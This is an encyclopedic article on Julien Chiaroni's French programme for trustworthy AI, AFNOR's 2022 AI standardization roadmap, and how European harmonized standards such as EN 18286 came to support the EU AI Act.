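# Julien Chiaroni on AI standardization: the AFNOR roadmap and harmonized standards for the EU AI Act

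## Who is Julien Chiaroni, and why did a French AI programme include standards?

Julien Chiaroni is a French engineer and research manager who directed a state programme on making artificial intelligence reliable enough to certify. The programme, the *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge") on securing, certifying and making reliable AI-based systems, included work on standards. A standard is a voluntary technical document, agreed by consensus in a recognized body, that sets out requirements, methods or terms. Standards for plugs, lifts and medical equipment have existed for decades. They matter for AI because the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, states in general terms what makers of risky systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

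Chiaroni came to the subject from public research. A short biography accompanies his article in the journal *Enjeux numériques* (Annales des Mines, 2021). He trained as an engineer in Grenoble and holds a research master's in materials and a specialized master's in digital humanities from Sciences Po. From 2008 to 2010 he coordinated the nanoscience and nanotechnology programme of the ANR, the French agency that funds research projects. For the next two years he was attaché for scientific and university cooperation at the French consulate in Hong Kong and Macao. He also worked at the CEA, a public research organization, first in its institute Leti and then in its technological research division, where part of the work was passing digital research on to industry. Just before the Grand Défi he was director of strategy and programmes at List, the CEA institute for digital technologies and AI,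 which had more than 700 researchers in those fields.

The Grand Défi belonged to the General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), the French prime minister's service for large public investments. *Building trust*, the English translation of Chiaroni's 2021 article, lists him as director of that single challenge. ActuIA, a French AI news site, gave him nearly the same title in July 2022. In a release that October, VDE, a German technology organization that was planning a Franco-German label for trustworthy AI with French partners, called him "Directeur des Grands Défis". The plural suggests a wider remit, though the release deals only with AI.

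### The programme and its three pillars

The French state set up an Innovation and Industry Fund in January 2018 to pay for disruptive innovation in industries it considered strategic. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* lists five Grands Défis that followed, including medical diagnosis with AI, cybersecurity and energy storage. Chiaroni's was about trust in AI systems. It focused on "critical" uses, where a mistake can injure someone or destroy property, as in a driverless car or an aircraft.

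In slides for a NATO audience Chiaroni divided the programme into three pillars: engineering methods, the assessment of applications, and standards.

The engineering work went to Confiance.ai, a consortium that the technological research institute SystemX led from January 2021. Thirteen French companies and research institutions backed it, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the CEA. According to VDE, about forty industrial and academic partners worked in Saclay and Toulouse on seven research projects. They wanted a shared platform of methods and tools that would let engineers build AI into critical products and have evidence that it works. Assessment was assigned to a project on approving autonomous vehicles, as PRISSMA's *The project* explains. Standardization went to AFNOR, the French national standards body, which represents France in the European and international standards organizations.

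Chiaroni's slides list Confiance.ai's budget as 45 million euros over four years. According to VDE's later release, France 2030, a national investment plan, put 30 million euros into the consortium. Partners' own contributions may explain the difference, but the release doesn't include a breakdown. For standards, ActuIA reports that the government committed 1.2 million euros from two other sources, the state's Future Investment Programme and its recovery plan.

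Even by the lower figure for Confiance.ai, standards received about four cents for every euro that went into engineering. Standards committees run largely on the time of experts whose employers pay them, so a national body needs public money mostly to organize the work and to bring in people who would otherwise not take part. The small share therefore does not show that the government thought standards unimportant.

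### What AFNOR had to do, and why

AFNOR received its mandate in May 2021 to "create the normative environment of trust" around the tools and processes for certifying critical AI systems, as quoted by ActuIA. "Normative" here refers to technical standards, *normes* in French, not moral norms.

Chiaroni's slides list four tasks for the standardization pillar. AFNOR was to draw up a standards roadmap, which it published in 2022, and coordinate it with the programme's research roadmap. In principle, this coordination would let methods from the laboratories reach the committees while the standards were still being drafted.

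It was also to build international cooperation. One result was a conference on 10 March 2022, during the French presidency of the EU. AFNOR hosted it with Confiance.ai and BDVA, a European association for data and AI. CEN and CENELEC (2022), two of the three European standards organizations, report that officials, companies and standards bodies discussed how voluntary standards could support a future EU regulation on AI. Such a conference builds contacts, but it is not evidence that any standard changed.

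The slides also include plans for an information platform to bring start-ups and laboratories into the work. According to ActuIA, it was needed because many French companies, especially small ones, did not see why standards mattered to them and took little part in writing them. ActuIA's *Julien Chiaroni*, an index of the site's articles about him, has a December 2021 entry on a joint press release by AFNOR, the SGPI and France Digitale about involving start-ups and small technology firms. The platform started in October 2022 as a sixteen-month project of AFNOR and Hub France IA, with France Digitale's support. The last of the four tasks was to support drafting by helping the French experts who sit on the committees and write the texts.

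The Grand Défi funded work on standards partly because, as its title indicates, it was meant to lead to certification, and a certifier needs an agreed text to certify against. An engineer may have an excellent test of an image classifier's robustness, but if every laboratory defines "robust" differently, a pass in one means little to a customer or regulator elsewhere. *Définir un cadre de confiance pour l'IA* (Fauroux, 2025), a set of AFNOR slides, describes the programme's idea as a pair of frameworks, one of regulation and one of standards, that together give developers and users enough security to put AI products on the market. The slides also quote Chiaroni, who tied public acceptance of AI to trust and to the usefulness of its applications.

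National advantage was the other part of the reason, and AFNOR and its partner wrote about it openly. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, the report on the platform project, lists building greater capacity to promote standards "of interest to France" among AFNOR's tasks. According to the report, whoever helps write the European standards can see early how the law will be interpreted technically, and can shape that interpretation. This is normal for a national standards body, and Germany had published its own AI standardization roadmap in 2020. But the pillar's aim of producing good technical standards could conflict with its aim of producing standards that suit French industry.

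### From a law to a standard to a check

The EU used this legal mechanism for products such as machinery and toys long before the AI Act. As an example, suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications.

Apart from bans, the AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it belongs to a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Recruitment is in Annex III, so the company's software is normally high-risk. Among other things, the company must design the software so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Act lists abilities the overseer should have, such as understanding the system's limits and being able to stop it, but does not prescribe a test for them.

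The European Commission then asks the European standards organizations to fill in the detail, through a document called a standardization request. For the AI Act the request covers ten subjects:

- risk management;
- governance and quality of datasets;
- record keeping through logs;
- transparency and information for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- quality management by the provider, including monitoring after sale;
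- conformity assessment.

A harmonized standard is a European standard written in response to such a request. Committees of experts draft it. European Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers and try to catch gaps between the draft and the law early, but they do not write the text.

Once the standards organizations publish the finished text, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard reflects the legal provisions accurately, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which requirement. If an authority doubts that the recruitment software allows proper oversight, it has to show what is wrong. The presumption applies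 only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on human oversight doesn't help the company with the requirements for its training data.

Following a harmonized standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses another method must show for itself that the method satisfies the Act. Hub France IA therefore overstates the case when it calls these standards technical requirements "necessary" for compliance. Its claim that they will become the requirements *de facto* is more plausible, because a small firm with no legal department has little reason to devise its own proof of compliance when it can buy a recognized standard.

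Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a system meets the requirements. Either the provider or a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state, carries it out. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives notified bodies a smaller role than Hub France IA described when it wrote that they would examine all high-risk systems. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. The provider of a biometric system may choose to do so only if it has applied harmonized standards in full; otherwise it must go to a notified body. AI in products under Annex I goes through the product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside body.

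### Two committees

Much of the work takes place in two committees with similar names and different legal weight.

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint AI committee, in June 2021. It writes the harmonized standards for the AI Act. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies, so a French engineer who wants to influence the text on robustness applies to AFNOR.

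SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Its working groups cover subjects including basic terms, data and trustworthiness, and it advises other ISO and IEC committees that cover products containing AI. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a Luxembourg data sheet, counted 39 published standards and 46 projects in November 2025.

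An SC 42 standard has no special force in EU law by itself. The European organizations can adopt all or part of it under cooperation agreements with their international counterparts, and the Commission prefers this route when the content fits. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI activities. The Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires of providers, so it asked for a new European standard. AFNOR therefore had to work in both SC 42 and JTC 21, since it might have to argue again in JTC 21 for proposals that SC 42 had already accepted.

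### Standards work before the law

Hardly any of this system existed for AI when Chiaroni first wrote about it. His main article appeared in March 2021, and he had to rely on a 2020 Commission white paper for a definition of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. ActuIA wrote that the Grand Défi "served as the technical framework" for the proposal. That is hard to accept as an account of how the Commission drafted it, because Confiance.ai was then about three months old.

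AFNOR's mandate followed in May and JTC 21 in June. The Commission issued its standardization request in the spring of 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the law the standards were meant to support. The two institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations applying in stages after that. Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*, so the consortium had done almost all its work on critical AI before the Act was in force.

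## Why does Chiaroni say that AI rules need standards and conformity assessment?

Chiaroni argues that principles and laws are essential but not enough, because someone has to prove that a given system follows them. He made this case for standards in March 2021, before there was a draft AI Act, in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle*, an article for *Enjeux numériques*. The article deals mainly with industrial products that can injure people, and with the evidence a manufacturer would need before putting AI in control of one. Later texts that he edited or signed with others extend this reasoning to the kind of regulation the EU was preparing.

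### The argument of the 2021 article

The argument starts from deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, so nobody programs the model rule by rule. Anyone can examine the inputs and outputs, but the process between them is opaque. According to Chiaroni, users therefore generally do not know how such a system works, and designers do not know how to guarantee that it works properly. The designers' problem matters more for his argument. Most drivers could not explain their car's brake controller either, but its engineers can trace its behavior to a specification.

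This is tolerable for many uses. Chiaroni quotes a 2019 speech by the French armed forces minister, who said that a machine that recommends the wrong film for Sunday night may spoil the evening but does little other harm. Driverless cars are more dangerous. He writes that changes to what a car perceives have sometimes made its guidance system drive against the traffic, and gives Tesla as the example. He classes driverless cars, pilot assistance, medical diagnosis and industrial control as "critical", and expects AI to spread slowly in such products without guarantees. Safety and industrial policy therefore support the same conclusion in the article, because the missing evidence endangers users and keeps manufacturers from selling.

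Chiaroni defines an AI system as data, one or more algorithms, and the electronics that run them. The data are part of the product because the model is estimated from them. He argues that people can trust the system only if a guarantee covers all of these parts, along with the context of use and the product's life cycle. For example, certifying only the algorithm in a pedestrian detector would give a vehicle's passengers very little assurance. The detector may do well on a laboratory server but run too slowly on the vehicle's chip, or miss people in snow because the training images contained no snow.

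He then says that a system should be responsible, which includes not discriminating against a group of people. It should also be reliable, which includes being robust and controllable. A robust system gives correct answers even in unfamiliar situations or under attack, and a controllable one does only what its makers expect. Finally, the system should be explainable, or at least open to audit, so that people can understand and correct a wrong decision.

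Certification comes last and applies to fewer systems. Chiaroni describes it as conformity with specific requirements, with the level of strictness set in the system's specification, and he wants it only where the sector and the risk require it. The French title reflects this with the word *voire* ("or even"), which makes trust the general aim and certification a stronger demand for some products.

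Chiaroni would supply the proof through engineering methods, evaluation and standards, which became the three pillars in his NATO slides. Good engineering produces evidence as the work proceeds, and he expects this to reduce the number of tests needed at the end. For instance, if engineers can document that the training data include every type of junction on a route, testers can concentrate on rarer events. Evaluation then checks whether the finished system conforms to its requirements, and he considers this conformity assessment central to certification.

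Chiaroni spends only one paragraph of the article on standards. He calls voluntary standards essential for handling ethics and safety, for digital sovereignty, and for meeting the needs of sectors such as health and transport, including on liability. He points to work then under way at ISO on terminology, ethics and risk management. But he does not explain why the requirements must come from a voluntary committee. A regulator could write them itself, and he cites a 2020 AI roadmap from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. His argument shows the need for shared requirements that someone can check, and consensus standards are one way to get them. Such standards draw on the knowledge of the people who build the systems, but those people also have an interest in easy tests.

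### A driverless shuttle

This kind of proof is unavoidable for autonomous vehicles, and the Grand Défi's PRISSMA project dealt with their approval. A town might, for example, want a driverless shuttle between its station and its hospital.

The manufacturer and operator first specify the route, the top speed, the weather and light in which the shuttle may run, and what it must do when conditions fall outside those limits. Chiaroni calls this the domain of use, and without it nobody can tell whether a test is relevant. The team then simulates situations that are too dangerous to stage on a street, such as thousands of versions of a child stepping out from behind a parked van. They repeat some of these scenarios on a closed track with the real vehicle and dummies. Next, they test the shuttle on its actual route, where it encounters delivery bikes, roadworks and other things that were not in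 the simulation. Finally, the manufacturer assembles the results in an approval file for the authority that decides whether the shuttle may carry passengers.

A standard can help at each stage by setting the terms the specification uses to describe the domain of use, the minimum set of scenarios, the conditions under which a simulated result counts as evidence, and the contents of the file. Without one, a neighbouring town that buys from a different manufacturer will receive a file that it cannot easily compare with the first. The standard also needs conformity assessment, because manufacturers can treat it as optional if nobody checks that they follow it.

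### From machines to rights

From April 2021, this argument could apply to a draft law. In May, Chiaroni, Zillner and Södergård (2021) published the twelve-page *Franco-German position paper on "Speeding up Industrial AI and Trustworthiness"*, which Chiaroni and Sonja Zillner edited. The paper summarized a series of workshops, and Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure initiative, attributes it to the association BDVA, so it represents a collective position and not Chiaroni's alone.

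The March article treats conformity assessment mainly as the last stage before certification. The *Franco-German position paper* gives it a somewhat larger purpose, which is to connect risk management and trustworthiness requirements to a company's industrial processes, with standards in "a central role". The paper also says that the whole framework would cost more than any private company in Europe could afford, and it calls for support from governments and the EU.

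By July 2022, Chiaroni was applying the argument beyond industry. He and Arno Pons, of the French think tank Digital New Deal, discussed the think tank's report *Trusted AI, a strategic opportunity for digital and industrial sovereignty* with ActuIA, which published their answers jointly. As examples of AI that governs people's lives, they cited access to consumer credit, job recommendations and health.

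When a shuttle hits a cyclist, everyone agrees that something went wrong. A recruitment program that ranks women too low causes no visible accident, so a standard has to include a measure of fairness to detect the problem. People who agree that discrimination is wrong can still disagree about that measure. The committee that chooses it is therefore making a partly political decision, even if the result looks like a technical clause.

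Chiaroni and Pons described a "chain of trust" that offers a partial answer. Charters set out values, regulations are turned into harmonized standards, and labels are based on audits, certification and investigation. Different bodies handle these stages, under a "separation of powers". For the recruitment program, this could mean that legislators prohibit discrimination, a standards committee decides how to measure it, an independent auditor measures it, and a public authority investigates complaints. They objected to private companies labelling themselves because they thought this made monopolistic firms even more opaque.

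In the interview, Chiaroni and Pons recommended official or state labels over private ones. They also wanted a European equivalent of NIST, the American measurement and standards agency, or of LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory. This body would issue EU labels intended to have influence outside the EU. The report contained 18 proposals, and the others they mentioned concerned institutions and markets, including joint governance of AI and data and support for start-ups that build software infrastructure.

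The French government seems to have wanted something less strict. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), from an EU-funded project on AI, data and robotics, lists France among fourteen member states that strongly favoured more self-certification. They reasoned that this would encourage developers to promote trustworthy AI without making the market hostile to innovation. The final Act also lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems. Self-assessment is cheaper, which may determine whether a small firm can enter a market, but it combines two of the powers that Chiaroni and Pons wanted to separate.

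The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, has made a proposal similar to their own. It suggested a European benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately, because the committee's standards concentrate on procedure and documentation. Such an institute would address a gap that labels do not fill, since even a fully independent public body can issue labels without having anything precise to test against.

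### Sovereignty and the Franco-German label

In the same interview, Chiaroni and Pons also emphasized the economic case. They contrasted a European AI that respects humanist values with American AI that serves Silicon Valley and Chinese AI that monitors citizens. They thought European industry could use trust to win back markets from the large technology companies. That only works if customers will choose products with proof of trustworthiness, and perhaps pay more for them.

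In October 2022 Confiance.ai and VDE agreed to create a joint label for trustworthy AI by 2023, according to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022). They expected it to make European industry more competitive and the AI Act easier to implement. Sebastian Hallensleben, VDE's head of digitalization and AI, was convinced that only labelled products would ultimately succeed, even worldwide, though the release offers no market evidence for this. Chiaroni said the label would start in France and Germany and then extend to the rest of Europe. Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label*, a version of the joint announcement, adds that a future European industrial alliance on AI would promote the label. Chiaroni and Pons had proposed such an alliance in July.

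The German starting point was VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (VDE SPEC 90012). It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. An assessor rates a product on detailed indicators, combines the ratings for each criterion and then for each of the five values, and uses the results to place the product in a trust class. A buyer can use this to compare two products. It is less useful for the shuttle, because the authority needs a minimum level of safety below which the vehicle may not run.

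The alliance also did not fit well with the "separation of powers", because members such as Airbus, Renault, Bosch and Siemens would help define a label that their own products might carry. Independent auditors could have limited this conflict of interest, but the label was still an industry one, announced three months after Chiaroni had joined Pons in recommending official labels.

The partners appear never to have issued the label. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024), part of a worldwide engineers' organization, announced a specification for assessing trustworthy AI, written with VDE, SystemX and Positive AI, whose own framework went into the text. The specification grades systems on six principles, from human oversight to social and environmental well-being, rather than simply passing or failing them. The association still called the label "upcoming" and invited others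 to help develop it. In April 2025 ActuIA reported that the Confiance.ai community still aimed to create a European system for evaluating and labelling AI, now through a group called the AI Trust Alliance. That July, IRT SystemX (2025) mentioned its work in the alliance and its seats on standards committees, but no finished label.

VDE's overview of its AI trust services lists the specification, an independent auditing service and a quality standard from MISSION KI, a German national initiative, but no Franco-German label. VDE (2025) announced in November that the MISSION KI standard is voluntary and comes with a digital testing portal. According to the IEEE Standards Association, MISSION KI had used the joint specification in its work. So the cooperation had a practical result, but the MISSION KI standard is for low-risk AI, while Chiaroni was originally concerned with cars and aircraft.

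### Can anyone test AI well enough to standardize the tests?

The most serious difficulty with Chiaroni's argument appears in his own article, where he asks which metrics are best for evaluating AI, how to run enough tests, and how to qualify the simulators that would make so many tests possible.

The choice of metric can hide a dangerous fault. Even if the shuttle detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians, many of those it misses may be in wheelchairs. This is part of Chiaroni's worry about whether the test data represent the domain of use.

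Suppose each shuttle trip independently has the same probability *p* of a serious failure. The probability of *n* trips without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trips without a serious failure to bring this probability below 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* trips. For a limit of one serious failure in a million trips, that means three million trips without one. Ten shuttles each making a hundred trips a day would need more than eight years. If the engineers retrain the model in the meantime, the earlier trips no longer provide the same evidence about the current version.

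This is why Chiaroni wants much more use of simulation. A simulator can run three million trips far faster than a fleet can, but if it models the glare of low sun on a wet road incorrectly, it will repeat the error whenever those conditions occur. He suggests setting requirements for the simulator, feeding it real data and comparing its results with real tests. These checks are sensible, but they justify trusting the simulator only in conditions similar to those tested. Testers most need simulation for rare events, which have the least real data.

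The general problem remained five years later. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write that standardization requires stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. This is often not possible with AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but the system will not run under those conditions in actual use. Providers may depend on other people's data with incomplete documentation. Models can often score well on benchmarks by relying on superficial patterns, and a small change in the data can then cause a large drop in performance. Models and their surroundings also change after release, so a single test at launch is not enough. For many systems, there is still no explanation of the inner workings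 that engineers would accept as proof of safety, which is the problem Chiaroni started from.

Bisconti and Galisai still support standards, but they propose defining a reproducible test differently. Two laboratories should get similar measurements of a property, such as the error rate, within limits stated in advance, even if the system's outputs differ. A laboratory would first measure the system under fixed conditions, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changes, with confidence intervals. The provider would supply a test environment so that outsiders could repeat the tests.

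They would also divide the standards into two layers. General AI standards would specify families of tests, documentation and logs, and sector profiles would set the thresholds. For example, a profile for clinical decision support might require a minimum rate of correct detections, while a rail profile might require something different. The provider would present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to its supporting evidence and states the remaining risk. The provider would update it when the system changes.

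Bisconti and Galisai's approach fits Chiaroni's insistence on considering the whole system and its context, and it answers some of his questions. Sector profiles are a reasonable place to choose metrics. Confidence intervals show how much a given number of tests has established, but they do not reduce the time that three million trips would take. Bisconti and Galisai do not say how to qualify a simulator. Stability is also a limited criterion, because a shuttle that overlooks wheelchair users in every run gives stable results. Only a well-chosen threshold will catch that failure, so the approach depends heavily on sector profiles that further committees would have to write.

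Immature test methods are therefore a stronger objection to some standards than to others. A committee can already require a company to document its data, keep logs, analyse hazards and report uncertainty. It is much harder to write a test with a pass mark that would hold across many kinds of AI. A provider that meets these process requirements shows that it worked carefully, which is useful but falls short of the proof of a system's behaviour that Chiaroni asked for in 2021.

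Chiaroni's later work has been on checking AI systems after release. In February 2025 he was one of twenty signatories of an op-ed in the newspaper *La Tribune*, as founder and managing director of Safenai. Pons also signed. According to IRT SystemX's *Without trust, AI will remain an industrial mirage* (2025), the op-ed argued that people underestimate trust, which industry needs before it can adopt AI on a large scale. Safenai's software continuously checks AI in production for robustness, data quality and possible bias, according to CEA's *SafenAI, a SaaS platform for industrial IA lifecycle governance* (2025). The CEA adds that only 15 per cent of industrial AI projects reach implementation, and blames a lack of proof of safety and reliability. It gives no source for the figure, and it runs a joint laboratory with the company. Chiaroni made much the same argument when he was a public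 official, but he now also has a commercial interest in the demand for such proof.

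## What did the 2022 AFNOR roadmap propose, and what did France do with it?

AFNOR's roadmap covered six areas in which France wanted AI standards, from the qualities that make a system trustworthy to easier access for small firms. French experts then took parts of it to JTC 21 and SC 42. By the summer of 2026, JTC 21 had merged the two projects most closely tied to France into larger European work, most of which was unfinished. AFNOR had thought two international standards could become harmonized standards for the AI Act, but neither had by then.

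AFNOR based the roadmap on a consultation in the summer of 2021, shortly after it received its mandate. According to ActuIA, 260 French AI players took part. ActuIA reported the roadmap's publication on 25 April 2022. AFNOR had neither a mandate nor any consultation results in March 2021, the date Hub France IA gives for the roadmap.

AFNOR produced the roadmap as part of the programme Chiaroni directed. In a statement that Fauroux quotes, Chiaroni put the market at 50 billion euros and said that supporting French AI firms required standardization. He did not give a source for the figure.

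### The six axes

The first axis was trust. AFNOR chose six characteristics: security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness, including non-discrimination. For each, it wanted a definition, a description of the concept, technical requirements, and metrics and controls. For the driverless shuttle, a robustness standard might define robustness as the ability to keep detecting people when conditions change, and list the changes that count, such as rain or a dirty lens. It could then require the shuttle to stop when detection becomes too poor, and explain how to measure the share of pedestrians it misses in heavy rain. Metrics are harder to write than definitions because they need repeatable tests, which Bisconti and Galisai still found lacking for much of AI in 2026.

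Governance and management came second. Poor data, poor design and inadequate checks before use can all make an AI application risky, so AFNOR wanted companies to analyse these risks and run quality and risk management systems. A standard for such a system typically covers who is responsible for what, which reviews the company must hold and which records it must keep, but it does not set a threshold that the product itself must meet.

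The third axis covered human oversight and incident reporting. Standards would help people supervise a system and take over when it leaves its normal operating range. Companies would report major incidents fast enough to stop them from spreading. After an accident, auditors would examine both the product and the standards behind it. Examining the standards is sensible because a shuttle can meet a standard and still hit someone if the standard left out a common situation.

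Fourth, AFNOR wanted standards on the competence of certification bodies. These bodies would need trained staff, and methods and tools for assessing AI, to check both a company's development process and its product. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists one finished standard of this kind, ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 published in 2025 for bodies that audit AI management systems. Those audits examine a company's processes. JTC 21's framework for assessing conformity with the AI Act was still a draft in July 2026.

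The fifth axis, on digital tools, was mainly about simulation. Engineers can use simulated data to design, train, test and audit a system, and can repeat simulated tests as often as they like. AFNOR wanted standards for qualifying simulators, a problem Chiaroni had raised in his 2021 article, and for connecting simulations to one another and to digital twins, which are virtual models of real objects. None of the main projects that Portail Qualité lists for the two committees has simulation in its title. Committees for particular sectors may be better placed to write a standard for qualifying simulators, since a road simulator and a flight simulator have to reproduce different things.

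The last axis was simpler access to standards, which led to the platform for small firms.

Much of what the roadmap proposed also appears in the Commission's 2023 standardization request. This does not show French influence, because the Commission had published its draft AI Act before AFNOR began its consultation, and that draft already covered oversight, robustness, transparency and conformity assessment. The Commission also made datasets a separate subject, which AFNOR had not done.

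### How a French proposal reaches a vote

If an engineer at a small French firm thinks a European draft standard on robustness overlooks dirty camera lenses, her comment would normally go through AFNOR's AI committee, which Patrick Bezombes chaired when the roadmap came out. People can also take part through European organizations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses, according to the JTC 21 dashboard in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

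If she wants a new standard, the members of JTC 21 first vote on whether to start the project. A working group then writes the text. Its editor proposes an answer to each comment, and experts who disagree can ask the group to reconsider. The Commission sees drafts meant for the AI Act before public enquiry, when the national members vote and comment. To approve a draft, enough members must vote in favour, and they must represent a large enough population. The draft quality management standard missed both thresholds in January 2026, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter.

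A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 can skip that vote if the enquiry succeeds. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version of the standard. The engineer's comment at the enquiry may therefore come too late to change the first edition, so she has to take part while the working group is still drafting. Large companies can more easily spare someone to do this.

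SC 42 also works through national members, but they come from all over the world. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's finished standards, develop standards jointly with it under ISO and IEC leadership, as it did for logging, or write its own. In *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2022), Bezombes, by then also vice-chair of JTC 21, shared the Commission's preference for international standards where they fit. His reasons for writing a European standard instead included EU values, the AI Act's timetable and its concern with fundamental rights as well as health and safety. According to a 2024 CEN-CENELEC presentation, JTC 21 had two years for work that usually takes three to five.

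### What happened to the French projects

According to Hub France IA, France was leading European work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks. Bezombes included both in his October 2022 list of texts that JTC 21 was considering for harmonization.

The work on characteristics became the AI trustworthiness framework. By August 2024 its editor was Piercosma Bisconti, co-author of the 2026 paper on reproducible tests. National experts received a working draft that November and had four weeks to comment, according to *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts. In February 2026 the framework had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's July list has separate drafts on logging, transparency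 and oversight, all unfinished. It includes no draft on accuracy and robustness, but it covers only major projects.

AFNOR's six characteristics were therefore split among different documents. Security and fairness have their own European drafts, on cybersecurity and bias, and safety is part of risk management. For explainability, the July list includes only an international technical specification, which SC 42 published in 2025. StandICT.eu describes the framework's requirements as "high-level", which suggests that the framework will not supply the detailed metrics AFNOR wanted.

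The risk catalogue was meant to help companies notice dangers they might otherwise miss. For the shuttle, an entry could link a source of risk (no snow in the training images) to a harm (a collision) and to countermeasures, such as adding winter images or keeping the shuttle in its depot when it snows. By August 2024, JTC 21 had replaced this project with a broader standard on risk management. The British standards body BSI put a proposal for that standard out for comment. The proposal includes the check lists as an "informational resource" and says they are not exhaustive, so a company could not prove that it manages risk properly just by working through them.

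The risk management draft went to enquiry in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. Portail Qualité still lists the check list separately as a planned technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. In either form, the catalogue would be reference material rather than the harmonized standard Bezombes considered in 2022.

French experts also had more specialized roles. Arnault Ioualalen, of the French company Numalis, edits international standards on the robustness of neural networks. One covers formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within limits for a range of inputs. Another covers statistical methods and was in its final ballot in spring 2026. These standards are probably the closest to the technical checks in the roadmap's first axis.

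Juliette Fropier, who is responsible for AI at a unit of the French ecology ministry, was editor of a European project on the environmental impact of AI in 2024. By 2026, JTC 21 was drafting a full standard on the subject. Enrico Panai, whom StandICT.eu lists under France, edited a text on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. SC 42 was still developing that text in July 2026. Bezombes leads work on a guide to how the AI Act standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, this guide will not give a presumption of conformity.

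These positions show that French experts were active. They are weaker evidence of French influence, because an editor has to write what the group agrees on, and none of these sources links the appointments to Grand Défi money.

### Were ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 the right standards for Europe?

In 2022, SC 42 was drafting two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. AFNOR thought they could spread worldwide like ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, and become harmonized European standards. This was a reasonable guess at the time, and Bezombes had both on his list that October.

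The forecast was partly right. JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as a European standard, and in early 2026 the national members were voting on whether to do the same with ISO/IEC 42001. But a European standard is not automatically a harmonized one, and JTC 21 stated on its dashboard in August 2024 that the Commission would not harmonize ISO/IEC 42001. The committee had also declined to write the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context".

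JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for quality management. The table compares its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), with ISO/IEC 42001 as Fauroux's slides present it.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Organizations that develop, supply or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Purpose | To manage AI responsibly, with objectives the organization defines | To comply with the AI Act |
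| Main risks | Risks to the organization, and effects on people and society | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Choice of measures | The organization goes through a list and justifies what it includes or leaves out | The provider identifies the legal requirements that apply and plans how to meet them |

The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas the ISO 9001 definition includes what customers expect. An employer might be happy with recruitment software that ranks women too low, because it fills vacancies quickly and nobody has checked the rankings. That software would still have a quality problem under the European definition.

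The maker of the software could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have gaps in meeting the AI Act, even though assigning responsibilities and assessing the effects on applicants for the certificate would have been useful. Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment, and BSI (2026) finds that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers this. The European draft does, and it also covers monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and providers may add the new requirements to a management system they already run.

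CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that it has been an applicable harmonized standard since 14 October. AFNOR correctly foresaw that the law would need a quality management standard, but companies that prepared with ISO/IEC 42001 have more to do than the roadmap led them to expect.

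### Bringing in small firms

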